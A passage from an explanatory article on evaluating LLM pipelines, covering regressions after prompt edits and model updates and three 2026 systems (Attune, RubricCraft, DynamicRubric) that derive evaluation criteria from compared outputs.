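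Adding generic rules raised Qwen's extraction result from 4 to 22 but lowered its cited-answer result from 26 to 9. A developer who reran only the extraction checks would have seen a large improvement and released the new prompt. The guidance in the last column included instructions to respect each task's format and sources, but Qwen still gave fewer acceptable cited answers than with the original prompt.

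Many of the smaller differences, such as Llama's fall from 19 to 16, could be due to chance because Commey ran each case only once. Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large for that. Its answers may not have become less accurate, though, since the checks tested for citation markers and expected words, not whether the source supported each claim. The original prompts were deliberately simple, which left a lot of room for improvement on extraction. Both models are small and old, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current frontier models. The results still show why a developer should rerun every assertion after an edit, including those for instructions that the edit didn't change.

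A model update can cause regressions even when the prompt stays the same. Ma and colleagues used four prompts to classify comments as toxic or non-toxic with five GPT-3.5 models released in 2022 and 2023. They treated every pair of models as a possible update and compared the models' accuracy on 1,000 online comments and 174 GitHub discussions. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons, and most of those drops were larger than 5%.

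The effect of a model update depended on the prompt and the data. When OpenAI replaced the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the June version, accuracy on the online comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two examples. Developers who used the model's general name received this update automatically. Switching from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised average accuracy on the online comments by 11.8 percentage points but lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8 points.

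Better averages also concealed new errors. Across all the comparisons, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, at least one correct prediction became wrong. On GitHub, 90% of the regressions involved toxic discussions, though these made up less than half of the data.

Ma and colleagues conclude that developers should test meaningful groups of inputs, which they call slices. A test that fails whenever one prediction changes would fail constantly, while an average over all the data can hide a serious problem. In the film pipeline, useful slices might be films without awards and users whose profiles mention their ethnicity. The developer would compare each assertion's failure rate within each slice before and after the update.

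These figures describe obsolete models, and they may overstate how often an ordinary update causes harm, because some of the pairs skipped intermediate models. The later evidence from GPT-4o and Llama 3 points to the same problem, especially for requirements missing from the prompt. It is also unclear how large a change should count as a regression when outputs vary from run to run. *From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, Broccia and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an open question after a workshop discussion among six participants.

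### Systems that derive criteria from outputs

If people discover criteria by looking at outputs, software may be able to discover some the same way. Three systems from 2026 try this in different ways, but all of them compare several texts, because a difference between two texts can suggest a criterion that neither suggests alone.

Attune, the scoring tool by Chopra and colleagues, has GPT-4.1 compare pairs of texts and give reasons for each choice. To save money, the tool compares only about a quarter of all possible pairs. Attune then merges the reasons into a list of criteria and assigns scores that contradict as few comparisons as possible. Users can edit the criteria, correct individual scores or set rules.

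Chopra and colleagues tested Attune on 86 descriptions of injured patients, 500 student essays and 500 products from search results. They compared it with a scoring prompt that an optimiser improved using the same feedback Attune received. The table shows how often each method's score exactly matched the human one.

| Task | Prompt, no feedback | Attune, no feedback | Prompt, expert rules | Attune, expert rules |
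|---|---|---|---|---|
| injured patients | 36% | 60% | 78% | 86% |
| essays | 12% | 18% | 41% | 58% |
| products | 54% | 56% | 56% | 62% |

Attune did better in every condition, but the scores without feedback don't test its criteria, because Attune calculates those scores from the comparisons. Adding written expert rules improved its accuracy by 26 percentage points for patients and 40 for essays, so comparing the texts evidently hadn't recovered everything in those rules.

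Eight domain experts also tried Attune. Unlike the EvalGen participants, they trusted the derived criteria quickly and rarely changed them after an initial check. The criteria may have been more stable because they came from the data, or the experts may have accepted a plausible list too easily. The second explanation is supported by three experts who added criteria of their own, found that no text met them, and took this as a sign that Attune's list was complete, even though a quality missing from every text may be one the texts need. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can discover only qualities that the texts exhibit.

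RubricCraft writes and repairs criteria for tasks that an AI agent carries out in spreadsheets. Hasanbeig and colleagues illustrate it with a request to add a column of totals. One agent writes formulas, and another calculates the same numbers and pastes them in. Both columns meet the criterion that the totals are correct, but only the formulas will update when the data change. RubricCraft compares the attempts, detects that no criterion covers this difference, and adds one. It also looks for criteria that fail acceptable work or are too vague for a judge to apply.

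The main test used 777 spreadsheets that three models had produced for 259 tasks. RubricCraft's criteria passed 29.5% of the wrong spreadsheets and failed none of the 190 that the benchmark accepted. Criteria that a model had written from the task and the source spreadsheet passed 42.6% of the wrong ones. However, only RubricCraft had received information about the correct solution. In this test it used only one attempt per task for repairs, and its criteria worked about as well before the repairs as after. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to how RubricCraft writes its first list of criteria.

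In a separate experiment, RubricCraft compared attempts from three models and repaired the criteria for 20 tasks where a single attempt had revealed no problem. AI reviewers examined 19 of these repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, four neutral and four harmful. Some of the harmful repairs accepted a mistake that all three models had made. But the reviewers also found errors in the benchmark's own solution for 11 of the 19 tasks, so the answer the models agreed on was sometimes right. Agreement among the models doesn't show whether they or the reference solution made the mistake, so someone has to check.

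DynamicRubric writes new criteria for each group of responses in order to train the model that produced them. As *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) explains, a model's responses become more alike as it improves, and broad criteria such as clarity no longer separate them. The system therefore rewards criteria that some responses meet and others don't. If a share pₘ of the responses meets criterion m, and the criterion has weight wₘ, the reward is:

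```
separation = Σₘ wₘ × pₘ × (1 − pₘ) / Σₘ wₘ
```

A criterion adds the most to the separation reward when half of the responses meet it, and nothing when all or none do. The reward stays the same if every yes becomes a no, so it doesn't show whether meeting a criterion is good or bad. The researchers therefore added responses that already had a ranking. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 58.1% with both signals, 56.9% without the ranked responses and 52.7% without the separation reward. The ranked responses made only a modest difference, perhaps because the model that wrote the criteria usually got this right without them.

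The researchers also tested whether it helps to update the criteria as the model improves. After one round of training, they continued with either the original criteria writer or one updated on the improved model's responses. The updated version led to larger gains on all four benchmarks of writing and general requests. This supports revising criteria as outputs change, at least for training.

A developer monitoring a pipeline wants to keep the assertion about sensitive attributes even when every film note avoids mentioning the user's ethnicity and the criterion therefore earns a separation reward of zero. The assertions also have to stay the same long enough for failure rates to be comparable from week to week. A developer who changes them can restore the comparison by running the new set on stored outputs.

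Comparing outputs can also miss a fault that all of them share. If every film note reveals the ending, the software has no difference from which to propose a criterion about spoilers. If it bases criteria on what the notes have in common, it may even require a full account of the plot. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the criteria they wrote before seeing any outputs and approving every relaxation themselves. They can also add outputs from other models or from people to the comparison, since even one spoiler-free note written by a person would reveal the difference.
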